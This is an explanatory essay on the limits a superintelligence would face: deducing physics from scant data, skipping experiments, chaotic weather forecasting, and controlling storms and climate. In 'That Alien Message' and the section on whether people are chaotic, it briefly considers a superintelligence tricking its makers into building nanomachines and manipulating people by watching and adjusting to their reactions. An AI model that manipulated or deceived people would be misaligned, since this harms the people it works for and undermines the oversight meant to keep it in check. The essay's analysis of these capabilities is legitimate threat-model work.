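A planner can skip an experiment if it can work out the result from what it already knows. People disagree sharply about how often that would happen. The most ambitious claim comes from Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008), set in a world where the average IQ is 140. The stars begin to flicker in a code that contains a picture of about four million bits, and the next picture takes ten years to arrive. From a handful of pictures, scientists work out the physics of the senders' universe. The scientists' descendants eventually trick the slow-thinking senders into mixing proteins that build tiny machines.

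Yudkowsky concludes that people use only a tiny part of the information in what they see. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple on a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. It would seriously consider the theory, though it might not favour it yet.

He accepts that information theory sets a limit. On average, one bit of data can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. Twenty bits can therefore pick out one of about a million equally likely theories. A single webcam picture may contain millions of bits, and the basic equations of physics are short, so the limit does not refute his claim. But data can reach this limit only if every bit helps to distinguish the theories, and a bit that would be the same whichever theory was true rules out nothing.

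A computational physicist who blogs as titotal argues that nearly all the bits in such a video are useless in this way. Once a few frames have shown that the apple accelerates steadily, later frames add almost nothing. A video of two falling apples doesn't show that masses attract each other either, because both apples move down and neither visibly moves towards the other. The attraction between two small apples half a metre apart is a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on each apple billions of times harder. To explain the fall by Newton's law, the mind would have to suppose that an unseen object about 10²⁵ times heavier than the apple lay below the picture. Simpler explanations would be that the ground pulls on everything, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship.

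In titotal's view, intelligence cannot replace equipment that isolates one cause from the others. Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between two objects in a laboratory, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out the wind. Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's took centuries of precise observations of Mercury and, later, a photograph of stars during a solar eclipse.

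Yudkowsky and titotal are partly arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky says the mind would think of general relativity, whereas titotal mostly shows that it would have no good reason to believe the theory. Both could be right. Einstein built his theory on the fact that objects of different mass fall at the same rate, which is a real clue, but they would also appear to do so in an accelerating spaceship. A sufficiently powerful mind might quickly write down every simple theory of gravity and still need Cavendish's apparatus to choose among them, which it would have to do for most practical purposes.

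A real superintelligence would have the whole scientific literature to work from, not just three pictures of an apple, and titotal agrees that it could reach many conclusions far faster than people did from the same information. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, shows how much can remain to be found in existing data, since it did much better than decades of careful physical modelling. But it learned from protein structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring, so it also shows how much laboratory work may have to come first.

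### Can a clever planner avoid most experiments?

Yudkowsky and Soares accept the bottleneck formula but think the limit it sets would seldom matter. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on their book's website, illustrates the formula with a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip to an hour and twelve minutes, because choosing the groceries still takes an hour. They argue that research is different because thinking can reduce the time spent on experiments, whereas a faster car doesn't shorten the time spent in the shop.

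They suggest several ways to do this. A planner might find the answer in old observations, or replace a slow test with many quick, unreliable ones. It might run complicated tests together and separate the results afterwards, since the extra thinking would be easy for it. It could order one bacterium with genes for making every drug it wanted to test, instead of ordering each drug separately. It could also skip a test by designing a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right. Engineers already do something similar. They release unfinished software and repair it later because it is easy to change, but they plan a space probe very thoroughly because they cannot easily send another.

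Yudkowsky and Soares's historical examples are less convincing. They cite the Human Genome Project, which mapped most of the genome in its last two years, using better methods. But the project still took thirteen years instead of the expected fifteen, and the quick part came after more than a decade of work. They also argue that physicists lost little by waiting until the solar eclipse of 1919 to test general relativity on new data, because the theory already explained Mercury's orbit. This is true, but Einstein's problem had a short answer, and astronomers had already collected the decisive measurements. A biologist asking whether a new drug damages the liver has no equation that gives the answer, and perhaps no existing measurements either.

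*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, on the same website, concludes that experiments would probably not be much of a hindrance. The list of tricks makes it likely that a superintelligence would need fewer and shorter experiments than people do, but it includes no estimate, for any technology, of how long the remaining experiments would take after every trick had been used.

François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, doubts that reasoning can get much better. In posts from March 2026, quoted by Noah Smith on his blog Noahpinion, he describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper bound. He compares raising it to "making the ball rounder" rather than making a tower taller, because a ball that is already nearly round can't improve much. He thinks the smartest people are fairly close to the bound. Smith also quotes the computer scientists Arvind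 Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who predict that AI will never do much better than trained people at forecasting elections, because too much of the outcome is chance.

Chollet and Yudkowsky disagree, since Yudkowsky thinks even Einstein came nowhere near the best possible use of his data. Neither has measured how close people come to that limit. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is easier to test because elections recur and forecasters record their accuracy. As Narayanan and Kapoor accept, people can be far from the limit in at least some tasks, such as chess.

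Even if Chollet is right, a machine could still change a lot. He agrees that machines will have more speed and better memory than people, but he doesn't count either as intelligence, and he thinks people can get much of the same benefit from computers and other tools. Smith replies that people working together must still reduce what they know to words that others can follow. He suggests that some regularities in nature may be too complicated for any person to grasp or explain, but orderly enough for an AI to use. Language may be one example, since AI systems write fluently although linguists never found simple laws for it. Smith also imagines sensors recording thousands of small tricks that factory workers use without noticing, so that an AI could suggest improvements. The company would then have to test these suggestions, and Smith expects many to fail.

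### Evidence from 2026

Mathematics is the best test of what thinking alone can achieve, because a proof needs no laboratory. When Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems, appeared in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5%. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Noahpinion adds that an AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years, and that the best systems now solve problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős almost routinely. This is roughly what Jones's model predicts for a field where nearly all the work is thinking. It does not show that progress would be as fast in a field that needs experiments.

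Even in mathematics, checking can become the slow part. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors, so the 722 manuscripts can't all be counted as established theorems. When a manuscript does have a Lean proof, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim.

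AI systems have done less well when they also had to judge what counted as a good answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a general failure rate. The work ran on computers, without slow experiments on animals or cells, so the agents' judgement was the more likely weakness. A superintelligence would by definition have better judgement, so the study is better evidence about the AI systems of mid-2026 than about the limits of a superintelligence.

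Laboratory work also takes practical skill. Hong and colleagues (February 2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 novices to see whether AI models helped them with laboratory tasks, and found no significant difference on the main measure of success. A trial of that size can miss a modest benefit. The models dated from mid-2025, and no similar trial of 2026 models seems to exist. Still, the result suggests that good written advice may not be enough for someone who has never handled cells. A superintelligence could have the same difficulty with untrained helpers, but could avoid the problem by directing experienced technicians or robots.

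The most relevant case for a superintelligence would be an AI making a biological discovery from existing data. In September 2026, Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. But a research group in Copenhagen told *The New York Times* that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, much of the slow work was done before Claude contributed, and the case provides little evidence about how far an AI could have got without that work. Settling this would require a record of what the group had found, what it told Claude and what Claude then added.

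## How far ahead could it predict the weather and other chaotic systems?

In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so detailed prediction fails after a finite time. Amodei expects such systems to be among the things that limit powerful AI. Heninger and Johnson think people often assume a superintelligence would be much like the intelligence imagined in 1814 by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant. If it could also do the calculations, Laplace wrote, nothing in the past or future would be uncertain to it. Heninger and Johnson argue that this required exact knowledge, and that approximate knowledge of the present does not always give even an approximate forecast.

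### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023) analyses a simplified game of pinball. Three round disks stand at the corners of a triangle on a flat, frictionless board, and a ball bounces among them without losing speed. Each disk has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gap L between any two is 5 centimetres. The ball travels in straight lines and leaves each disk at the same angle it arrived, so anyone with a ruler and compass could draw its path.

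Now suppose that two balls approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart.

1. The disk is curved, so the balls hit it at points where the surface faces in slightly different directions. The difference is an angle of at least d/R, measured in radians.
2. The bounce doubles this difference, so the two paths leave the disk at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other.
3. By the time the balls have crossed the gap to the next disk, they are at least 2Ld/R apart.

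With Heninger's numbers, 2L/R is 5, so the distance between the balls grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If they start an atom's width apart, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, after 12 bounces the distance has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, to 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball is heading for the middle of the next disk, the other will miss it.

More intelligence does not help here, because the calculation is already easy and the forecaster's problem is not knowing exactly where the ball started. Heninger argues that nobody could know this to better than an atom's width, because under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle a more definite position means a less definite speed. This overstates the quantum limit, which for an 80-gram ball is around 10⁻¹⁷ metres, ten million times finer than an atom. But even an engineer who somehow reached that precision,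 despite the constant jiggling of the atoms in the ball and disks, could forecast only about ten more bounces.

### Why better measurements gain so little

The same arithmetic applies to any system whose errors double at a steady rate. If the starting error is e, the largest acceptable error is E, and errors double every T days, the forecast lasts for

T × log₂(E/e) days

Ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024, so making the starting error a thousand times smaller extends the forecast by about ten doubling times. Making the error a million times smaller extends the forecast by about twenty. Heninger and Johnson describe these as logarithmic returns. In the pinball game, where errors grow faster, a thousandfold improvement extends the forecast by just over four bounces.

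If errors in the weather forecast doubled once a day whatever their size, instruments a thousand times more accurate than ours would extend the forecast by ten days. A superintelligence could then forecast the weather for any future date if it could afford accurate enough instruments, though these would soon become extremely expensive as the forecast got longer.

### Why the atmosphere may be worse

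The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that better measurements could not extend detailed weather forecasts indefinitely. The atmosphere contains motions of every size, from gusts to weather systems thousands of kilometres across, and errors grow faster in the smaller ones. Suppose an error takes four days to spread from swirls 500 kilometres wide to swirls 1,000 kilometres wide, two days from 250 kilometres to 500, one day from 125 to 250, and so on, with the time halving at each smaller size. Better instruments could confine the starting errors to smaller swirls, but the errors would still reach the 1,000-kilometre swirls in 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + … days, which is always less than eight. These numbers are invented, but they show how the forecast horizon could stay finite however good the data. Beyond that horizon, a detailed forecast is no better than a guess based on the season.

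Selz and Craig write in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026) that in Lorenz's simplified model of turbulence, even the largest weather patterns became unpredictable after about two weeks. They use "butterfly effect" only for this kind of fixed limit. Pinball is chaotic but has no such limit, because its errors grow at the same rate however small they are.

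Later researchers used more realistic models to work out how the errors spread. Tiny errors grow fastest in thunderstorms and other places where moist air rises and releases heat, and within 6 to 12 hours the forecast has individual clouds in the wrong places. Waves in the air then carry the disturbance outwards, and the Earth's rotation turns it into larger errors in the winds, which keep growing until they reach the scale of the planet.

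Selz and Craig tested this with a physics-based model detailed enough to represent large storm clouds. They reduced the uncertainty in a present-day starting state to a thousandth and compared five runs that differed only by that much. Within 12 hours, the energy in the differences between the runs grew about 100,000-fold. Energy depends on the square of the wind speed, so the thousandfold reduction in uncertainty had lowered this energy a millionfold, and most of that reduction was gone in half a day. After about two days, the growth slowed to one doubling a day.

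All this evidence comes from simulations, since nobody can run the real atmosphere twice. Lorenz's 1969 model is also a poor basis for an exact figure. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, note that it left out some important processes, as Lorenz later acknowledged. They trace the two-week figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model doubled every five days and extrapolated from that rate.

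### How much room is left for better forecasts

Meteorologists often judge a forecast by how well its departures from normal weather match the real ones. A correlation of 0.6 between the two is the usual threshold for a useful forecast, and the best AI models stay above it for about nine days. Heninger and Johnson say that conventional simulations predict the weather less accurately than historical averages after about ten days.

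Newer estimates of the forecast horizon are somewhat longer than two weeks. Vonich and Hakim cite one study in which starting errors ten times smaller than today's extended forecast skill outside the tropics to about 15 days. Other experiments compared nearly identical simulations, and the differences between them stopped growing at 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. Averaging many forecasts can extend some skill to about 23 days because random errors cancel, but the average loses detail.

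If these estimates are right, a superintelligence could add roughly a week to today's forecasts for Europe or North America. Most of that week would come from the first improvements in the data. Selz and Craig cite an estimate that the butterfly effect takes over once starting errors fall to about a tenth of their present size, and beyond that point further improvements add less and less time.

### What machine-learning models have added

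Conventional forecasters solve the equations that describe how air moves. Since about 2022, researchers have also trained neural networks on about 40 years of reconstructed past weather. A network such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast or Huawei's Pangu-Weather predicts the state of the atmosphere 6 or 24 hours ahead from its current state, then uses that prediction as the next input. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) cites results in which such networks outperform the best physics-based models at forecasts up to ten days ahead and run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster.

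This success overturned the view of Lorenz and others, who had doubted that anyone could forecast the weather well from past data alone. One estimate was that doing so would require 10³⁰ years of records, but it assumed a forecaster who looks for a past day resembling today and expects the same weather to follow, which is not how the neural networks work.

However, the networks do not seem to reproduce the butterfly effect. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) ran Pangu-Weather from several very slightly different starting states, and the differences grew only slowly. Taken at face value, this would mean better data could extend the forecast without limit. In 2026 they tested Pangu-Weather and five other AI models, and none reproduced the effect in a physically sensible way. Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no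 rapid early growth of errors. In the other four, errors did grow fast, but the growth was numerical noise spread over the globe instead of concentrated in storms. For two of those four, it vanished when Selz and Craig ran the same model on a different type of processor.

Chen and colleagues examined four models that produce a range of possible forecasts instead of one. In three of them, the small-scale differences between forecasts started out as large as they could get, so only the fourth, NeuralGCM-ENS, could have shown those differences growing rapidly, and it did not. Both teams started their forecasts from 26 June 2021, when there were strong storms over North America. The simulations covered the whole globe, so they included many kinds of weather, but testing more dates would make the result more reliable.

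Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, suggest that this happens because the training data leave out the smallest and fastest motions. The networks therefore learn the average effect of small motions on large ones, but not how small errors spread. To test this, the team used a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, and trained 12 networks of the same design on data that varied in completeness. Those that saw only the slow variables, at long intervals, forecast them well but showed no butterfly effect. In those that saw everything, errors grew rapidly, as they should, and the forecasts were about seven times worse.

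The same team found a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions that step forward by different amounts. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and the one-hour version for only 2.0 days, but the way small errors grew in the one-hour version was much closer to that in a physics-based model. This is weaker evidence than the toy atmosphere result, because the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps, so its ordinary mistakes can build up more.

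If the explanation is right, an AI model can forecast very well and still be a bad guide to how far ahead forecasts could ever reach. The team even trained a network to predict the weather backwards in time, and its predictions stayed useful for 6.5 days, although a physics-based simulation run backwards breaks down almost at once.

### The 30-day result

Vonich and Hakim claim to have forecast the weather far beyond two weeks. They started GraphCast from the recorded state of the atmosphere on a given day and compared its forecast with the weather that followed. Then they calculated how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error, adjusted all the numbers slightly to reduce it, and repeated the process many times. For 732 starting times in 2020, this cut the error at ten days by 86% on average. For 61 of those times, they fitted the starting state to 32 days of weather.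 These forecasts stayed above the 0.6 threshold for 27.5 days and still showed some detectable skill at 33 days.

But a forecaster could not have done this at the time, because the method uses the weather it is supposed to predict. Similarly, someone who films a pinball for 20 bounces can work out where it started far more precisely than any camera could have measured, because each bounce magnifies differences in starting position fivefold. From that position they can "predict" all 20 bounces correctly, but nobody has that precision at launch because it comes from watching the ball. Vonich and Hakim accept this point. They claim only that such starting states exist, and leave open whether anyone could find them in time.

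It is also unclear whether they found the true state of the atmosphere or one that happened to cancel GraphCast's own mistakes. When they gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, its error after four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data, which may explain some of the difference. In a later paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting state alone and adjusted the network instead. This cut the average error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting state. A close fit therefore doesn't show where the original error was. They now doubt their earlier reading of the 30-day result and say they cannot tell where real correction ends and overfitting begins.

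Their original argument is still partly convincing. If small-scale errors ruined large-scale forecasts within two weeks, it is surprising that any starting state in such a coarse model could follow the real weather for a month. The fit was also not simple memorisation, because they adjusted only about 1.6% as many values as they had to match. But weather at neighbouring places and times is so similar that the values they matched contain much less independent information than their count suggests. The two-week limit is open to question, but nobody has yet made a real forecast that beats it by a wide margin.

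### Climate is easier than weather

A forecaster can say that July will be warmer than January in Paris without being able to say whether it will rain there on a given day next July. The weather on one day depends on details that chaos magnifies, while the average depends mostly on sunlight, the oceans and the composition of the air. Similarly, someone can work out how often pinballs escape from the disks even if they can't predict where one ball will be after 15 bounces. Such statistics are enough for many purposes. An engineer designing a dam needs to know how often a river floods and how high it rises, but not when each flood will happen.

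AI models can reproduce such statistics too. Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that networks trained on simplified output from detailed climate simulations closely match many of the simulations' long-term averages. They also warn that some simple models with missing variables wrongly predict the response to an outside influence, which would be a serious fault in a forecast of global warming.

Statistics are not always predictable either. Heninger and Johnson point out that in some chaotic systems the averages drift unpredictably, and that others can settle into different long-term patterns depending on how they start. They think a superintelligence might find regularities that people have missed in such systems, but could not recover the detail that chaos has destroyed.

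### Are people chaotic?

Heninger and Johnson extend their argument to the human brain. Experimenters have found chaos in single neurons, small networks of neurons and the sense organs of living animals, though all of these can also behave in an orderly way. Nobody knows whether the brain as a whole magnifies atom-sized disturbances into different decisions, or whether some orderly process damps them out first. Heninger and Johnson think it likely that chaos makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, but only plausible that some human abilities depend on magnifying atomic-scale events.

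If they are right, a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate people, because it could not always predict how someone would respond. A detailed computer copy of a brain would also be much harder to make, since it might have to include individual proteins or even atoms.

The argument about manipulation is strongest against precise control over a long period. If a person's thoughts are chaotic, no mind could choose a sentence today that would make that person do a particular thing in ten years. But ordinary manipulators don't need such control. A confidence trickster watches how the victim reacts and adjusts the story, and an advertiser needs only a small share of a large audience to respond. The argument about copying a brain has a similar weakness. A copy that soon made different choices from the original would be useless for predicting that person, but it might still think just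 as well.

### Acting without a long forecast

Heninger's own example, pinball, shows how a player can do well in a chaotic game. Expert players catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores points, and get it back in a predictable place. They score highly by keeping the ball away from the parts of the board where its motion is chaotic. Heninger notes this but still concludes that chaos puts a ceiling on a player's abilities. His calculation doesn't limit the score, because it only covers how well anyone can predict a ball that nobody touches.

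Frequent correction can often control chaos that a player cannot avoid. Suppose a machine locates the pinball to within a tenth of a millimetre before each bounce and uses a magnet to nudge it back on course. The error grows about fivefold between corrections, to half a millimetre, and the next nudge removes most of it. The machine can keep the ball bouncing among the disks indefinitely without forecasting more than one bounce ahead. Sometimes control requires no forecast. A rigid pendulum balanced upside down normally falls over, but it stays upright if a motor shakes its pivot up and down fast enough.

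A chaotic system can be easier to steer than an orderly one, because a small push at the right moment has large effects later. But whoever is steering must keep measuring the system and be able to push hard enough, soon enough. If the measurements or pushes stop, the errors start growing again. A magnet can steer one steel ball this way, but the atmosphere is vastly larger and much harder to measure.

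Limits on prediction also don't protect people from a more capable competitor. People live with chaos too, and they have still reached the Moon and built cities in the path of hurricanes, so chaos doesn't make planning useless. A superintelligence that could forecast a hurricane's landfall two days earlier than its rivals would have a real advantage, even if it knew nothing about next month's weather. Chaos does rule out plans that depend on a long chain of exact events, such as a particular storm closing a particular port in six months.

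## Could it control the weather?

Controlling the weather can mean making a cloud drop more rain or snow on a chosen valley, steering or weakening a storm, or setting the planet's climate. The larger tasks aren't always harder. People can already add a little snow to a valley and could probably cool the planet, but nobody has demonstrably moved a hurricane.

### Overpowering a hurricane

A hurricane is powered by heat released when water vapour from warm seas condenses into cloud and rain. Landsea's *How much energy does a hurricane release?*, on the website of the US weather agency NOAA, estimates that an average hurricane drops 1.5 centimetres of rain a day inside a circle with a radius of 665 kilometres, or 21 billion cubic metres of water a day. Condensing that much vapour releases heat at a rate of about 6 × 10¹⁴ watts. The world's power stations generated an average of about 3.5 × 10¹²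 watts in 2024, so a hurricane releases heat about 170 times as fast as people generate electricity.

Most of this heat lifts air inside the thunderstorms, and only about one part in 400 drives the winds. Landsea estimates the power of the winds from the rate at which they lose energy to friction. For each square metre of sea, that rate is the density of the air times a drag coefficient times the cube of the wind speed. With winds of 40 metres a second over a circle 60 kilometres in radius, the total is about 1.5 × 10¹² watts, or a little over 40% of the world's electricity.

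That figure understates the difficulty. Stopping the winds by force would mean delivering nearly half the world's electricity to one patch of ocean while the storm's heat kept generating new wind. Changing the temperature of the air is no easier. Warming all the air above a circle 100 kilometres in radius by one degree takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ joules, roughly a day of world electricity output. No law of physics forbids a civilisation from having that much energy to spare, but ours doesn't, and a more intelligent planner would need just as much.

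### Small pushes at the right moment

The atmosphere is chaotic, so a small early push can grow into a large change, which would take less energy than forcing the change directly. The American meteorologist Ross Hoffman proposed in 2002 that people could control the global weather this way. He argued that the pushes could become smaller as forecasters learned to observe and predict the atmosphere more accurately.

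Hoffman, Grassotti and colleagues, in *Controlling the Evolution of a Simulated Hurricane Through Optimal Perturbations*, tried the idea on a computer. Weather centres routinely calculate the smallest change to their estimate of the present weather that would make their model fit the latest observations. Hoffman's team used the same technique to find the smallest change that would make a simulated hurricane do less harm. The computer minimised

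total cost = size of the change + λ × (wind damage × value of the property hit)

where λ sets how heavily damage counts against the size of the change. Damage was zero for winds below 25 metres a second and complete at 90, with a smooth curve in between.

The team simulated two hurricanes from 1992, Iniki in Hawaii and Andrew in Florida, and let the computer change only the starting temperatures. Six hours later, the simulated Iniki's winds had dropped to around or below the damaging level, but they strengthened rapidly afterwards. For Andrew, the team counted the damage over the last two of the six hours. The area of damaging wind pulled back from the Florida coast until the sixth hour, but by the eighth it was spreading inland. The team concluded that a real controller would have to keep intervening.

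The changes still worked when the researchers tested them in a version of the model with a grid three times finer and more realistic physics, so they were not exploiting a quirk of the coarse version. But the researchers treated their simulation as reality, which meant the planner knew the storm perfectly. They also changed temperatures throughout the storm instantly, which no machine could do, and they describe the energy required as "enormous". Henderson, Hoffman and colleagues (2005), in *A 4D‐Var study on the potential of weather control*, also found that weakening the simulated Andrew took a lot of energy, since six hours gives a small change little time to grow. Hoffman's team did find that halving the grid spacing more than halved the energy, and hoped that this would continue down to details smaller than a kilometre, but nobody knows whether it would.

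Much smaller changes can work if they are spread over more time and space. *Maximizing Simulated Tropical Cyclone Intensity With Action Minimization* (2019) intensified a simulated cyclone with a series of changes, each too small to distinguish from noise. However, each change adjusted every value of wind, temperature, pressure and moisture in the model. Doing the same to real air would require an enormous number of tiny, coordinated adjustments. Anyone who could calculate how to weaken a storm this way could also calculate how to strengthen it.

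### Keeping a chaotic system on one side

Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, studied the principle in a far simpler system, three equations that Edward Lorenz published in 1963:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Plotted in three dimensions, the state (x, y, z) loops around one of two regions shaped like a butterfly's wings, then crosses to the other at irregular intervals. Miyoshi and Sun tried to keep it on one wing. Their controller could not see the true state and had to work from measurements with random errors. It repeated the same cycle throughout each run:

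1. It measured all three variables every eight time steps. One loop takes about 75 steps.
2. It ran three forecasts from slightly different estimates of the current state.
3. If any of the forecasts crossed to the other wing, it nudged the true state at each of the next seven steps. It took the direction of the nudge from the difference between a forecast that crossed and one that stayed.

Miyoshi and Sun tried each combination of settings 40 times. They counted a run as a success only if the state stayed on one wing for all 8,000 steps, or about 107 loops. Very few runs succeeded when the forecasts covered less than two and a half loops, and longer forecasts generally did better. With forecasts of four loops, nudges slightly larger than 0.04 (about 3% of the typical measurement error of 1.4) worked even when they changed only y or only z. Nudges in random directions did not work, and very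 large nudges tended to make control worse.

The controller's estimate of the state was typically wrong by 0.32, about eight times the size of an effective nudge. It still succeeded because it kept measuring and correcting. A weather controller could do the same, but unlike Miyoshi and Sun's controller, it would not have exactly the right equations and could not directly change whichever variable it chose. Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023), in *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, used small nudges to avoid extreme events in a larger chaotic model. Their controller could observe only part of that model, which is still far simpler than the atmosphere.

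### What a real system would need

The pushes would also be hard to time. If a disturbance doubles once a day, a push made eight days ahead grows 256-fold, while one made two days ahead grows only fourfold. But errors in the forecast grow too, so at eight days the planner may not know which way to push. Hoffman's team suggest pushing repeatedly, or changing the large-scale winds around a hurricane. These winds steer the storm, and they can tear it apart if they differ too much between low and high altitudes. They also change more slowly than the storm, so a planner could act several days ahead.

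Either approach would need three kinds of equipment:

- **Observations.** The planner would have to measure wind, temperature and moisture in fine detail over the ocean, where instruments are sparse. One reading per cubic kilometre, in a region 1,000 kilometres square and 10 kilometres deep, means ten million readings, and they would soon be out of date.
- **Forecasts.** The planner would have to compare many possible pushes before the weather changed. Neural networks are fast enough, but a planner who relied on those tested so far would misjudge the butterfly effect, which is the very thing it wanted to use.
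- **Actuators.** Something has to do the pushing. Hoffman's team discuss satellites that collect solar power and beam microwaves at a frequency that water vapour absorbs. Tuning the frequency would select the height at which the air warms.

A superintelligence could contribute most to the forecasts. It might write a better model of the atmosphere, find pushes that need less energy, and choose where the next measurement would be most useful. It could also design sensors and satellites, but somebody would still have to build and launch them. A single satellite of the kind Hoffman's team describe would deliver six gigawatts to a patch of air two kilometres square. Matching the power of one hurricane's winds would take 250 of them, and matching its heat would take 100,000. Small pushes are meant to avoid having to match either, but no such satellite has been built, and nobody has established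 how many would be enough.

It is therefore unclear whether anyone could steer a storm. The right pushes can do it in simulations, but nobody has a design for a machine that could make them. In the early 2000s, Hoffman's team expected that experiments with aircraft contrails or films of oil on the sea might begin in 10 to 20 years, and that active control of large weather patterns might follow in 40 to 50. No such experiment on a real hurricane seems to have taken place. Japan's government has funded research on weather control under its Moonshot programme, which aims to reduce the danger from extreme wind and rain by 2050.

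### Trials on real storms and clouds

The longest attempt to weaken real hurricanes was Project Stormfury, which the US government ran from 1962 to 1983. Clouds often contain supercooled water, which stays liquid below 0°C. Silver iodide particles make it freeze because they closely resemble ice crystals. Stormfury's scientists reasoned that freezing the supercooled water just outside the ring of thunderstorms around a hurricane's eye would release heat and so help a new, wider ring form. They expected this to weaken the winds, because air circling further out moves more slowly, as a spinning skater does with arms outstretched.

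Crews seeded four hurricanes on eight days, and on four of those days the winds fell by 10 to 30%. Research flights later found that hurricanes contain very little supercooled water and plenty of natural ice, so the silver iodide had almost nothing to freeze. Meteorologists also found that unseeded hurricanes often grow a wider ring and weaken. The winds might therefore have fallen anyway, and the project ended with no evidence that seeding had any effect.

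Seeding works better in winter clouds over mountains. In 2017 the SNOWIE research project released silver iodide from an aircraft flying back and forth over Idaho. Radar showed snow forming in zigzag lines that matched the aircraft's path, which is hard to explain unless the seeding caused it. On three days with little natural snowfall, the researchers could measure the extra snow. Seeding for between 20 minutes and an hour and a half produced snow containing about 120,000 to 340,000 cubic metres of water. An average hurricane drops about 60,000 times the larger amount as rain each day.

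SNOWIE shows that seeding can make snow fall, but not how much a region would gain over a whole season. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed the wider evidence, and its report *Cloud Seeding Technology* (2024) calls the benefits "unproven". Some of the studies it reviewed suggest up to 20% more rain or snow in the best conditions, according to The Water Report's *Exploring the Potential and Challenges of Cloud Seeding for Precipitation Enhancement*. In others, the effect was indistinguishable from zero (The National, 2025). GAO found that nine US states use cloud seeding anyway, while ten have banned it or considered a ban.

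Cloud seeding can already produce rain or snow locally if the right cloud is there. A superintelligence could probably choose which clouds to seed, and when, better than present operators do. But seeding adds no water to the air, and suitable clouds are often scarce during droughts. Making rain from a clear, dry sky would require bringing moisture from somewhere else, which would take an amount of energy closer to that of a storm.

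### Cooling the planet

Climate is easier to control than a storm because it doesn't require choosing the weather on a particular day. A volcano has already shown that the planet can be cooled. When Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in June 1991, it put roughly 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, the calm layer of air above most weather. The gas formed droplets that reflected sunlight, and by the following year the planet had cooled by about half a degree Celsius. At their peak, the droplets reduced the planet's energy supply by about three watts per square metre of its surface. That adds up to some 1.5 × 10¹⁵ watts, more than 400 times the world's electricity generation, which people could block with droplets even though they could not generate it.

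It is fairly clear how to cool the planet. Aircraft would carry sulphur dioxide or something similar to a height of about 20 kilometres. No aircraft in service can lift large loads that high, so engineers would have to design a new fleet, which is an ordinary engineering job. Estimates suggest that one degree of cooling would take around ten million tonnes of material a year.

*Geoengineering*, by MacMartin, Kravitz and Keith, describes its subject as the world's largest control problem. Nobody fully understands the climate, but an article from the IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) argues that feedback can compensate for this. An operator measures the global temperature, compares it with the target and adjusts the amount of aerosol, much as a thermostat adjusts a heater. In a climate model, this method held the average temperature at its target. On the real planet, the response would be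 harder to detect, because natural swings of a tenth of a degree or more from year to year would hide small effects. An operator might need several years to see whether an adjustment had worked, and faster thinking would shorten that only a little.

Some of the side effects also appeared after Pinatubo. Less rain fell over land in the year after the eruption, and the ozone layer thinned. But one eruption is an imperfect guide to a permanent programme, because the droplets fall out within a year or two and aircraft would have to replace them continually. New gas would also make existing droplets grow, and larger droplets reflect less sunlight per tonne and fall sooner. The method leaves carbon dioxide in the air, where it keeps acidifying the oceans. If the flights stopped suddenly, most of the warming they had offset would return within a decade or two.

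Lowering the world's average temperature is the best supported of the three kinds of control, and it hardly needs a superintelligence. Setting the climate region by region is far less certain. Carbon dioxide warms the planet day and night in every season, while droplets block sunlight only during the day, so the two effects do not cancel everywhere. In simulations, releasing aerosols at four latitudes could control a few broad features, such as the temperature difference between the poles and the equator, but no known arrangement would give every country the rainfall it wants.

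### Did it work?

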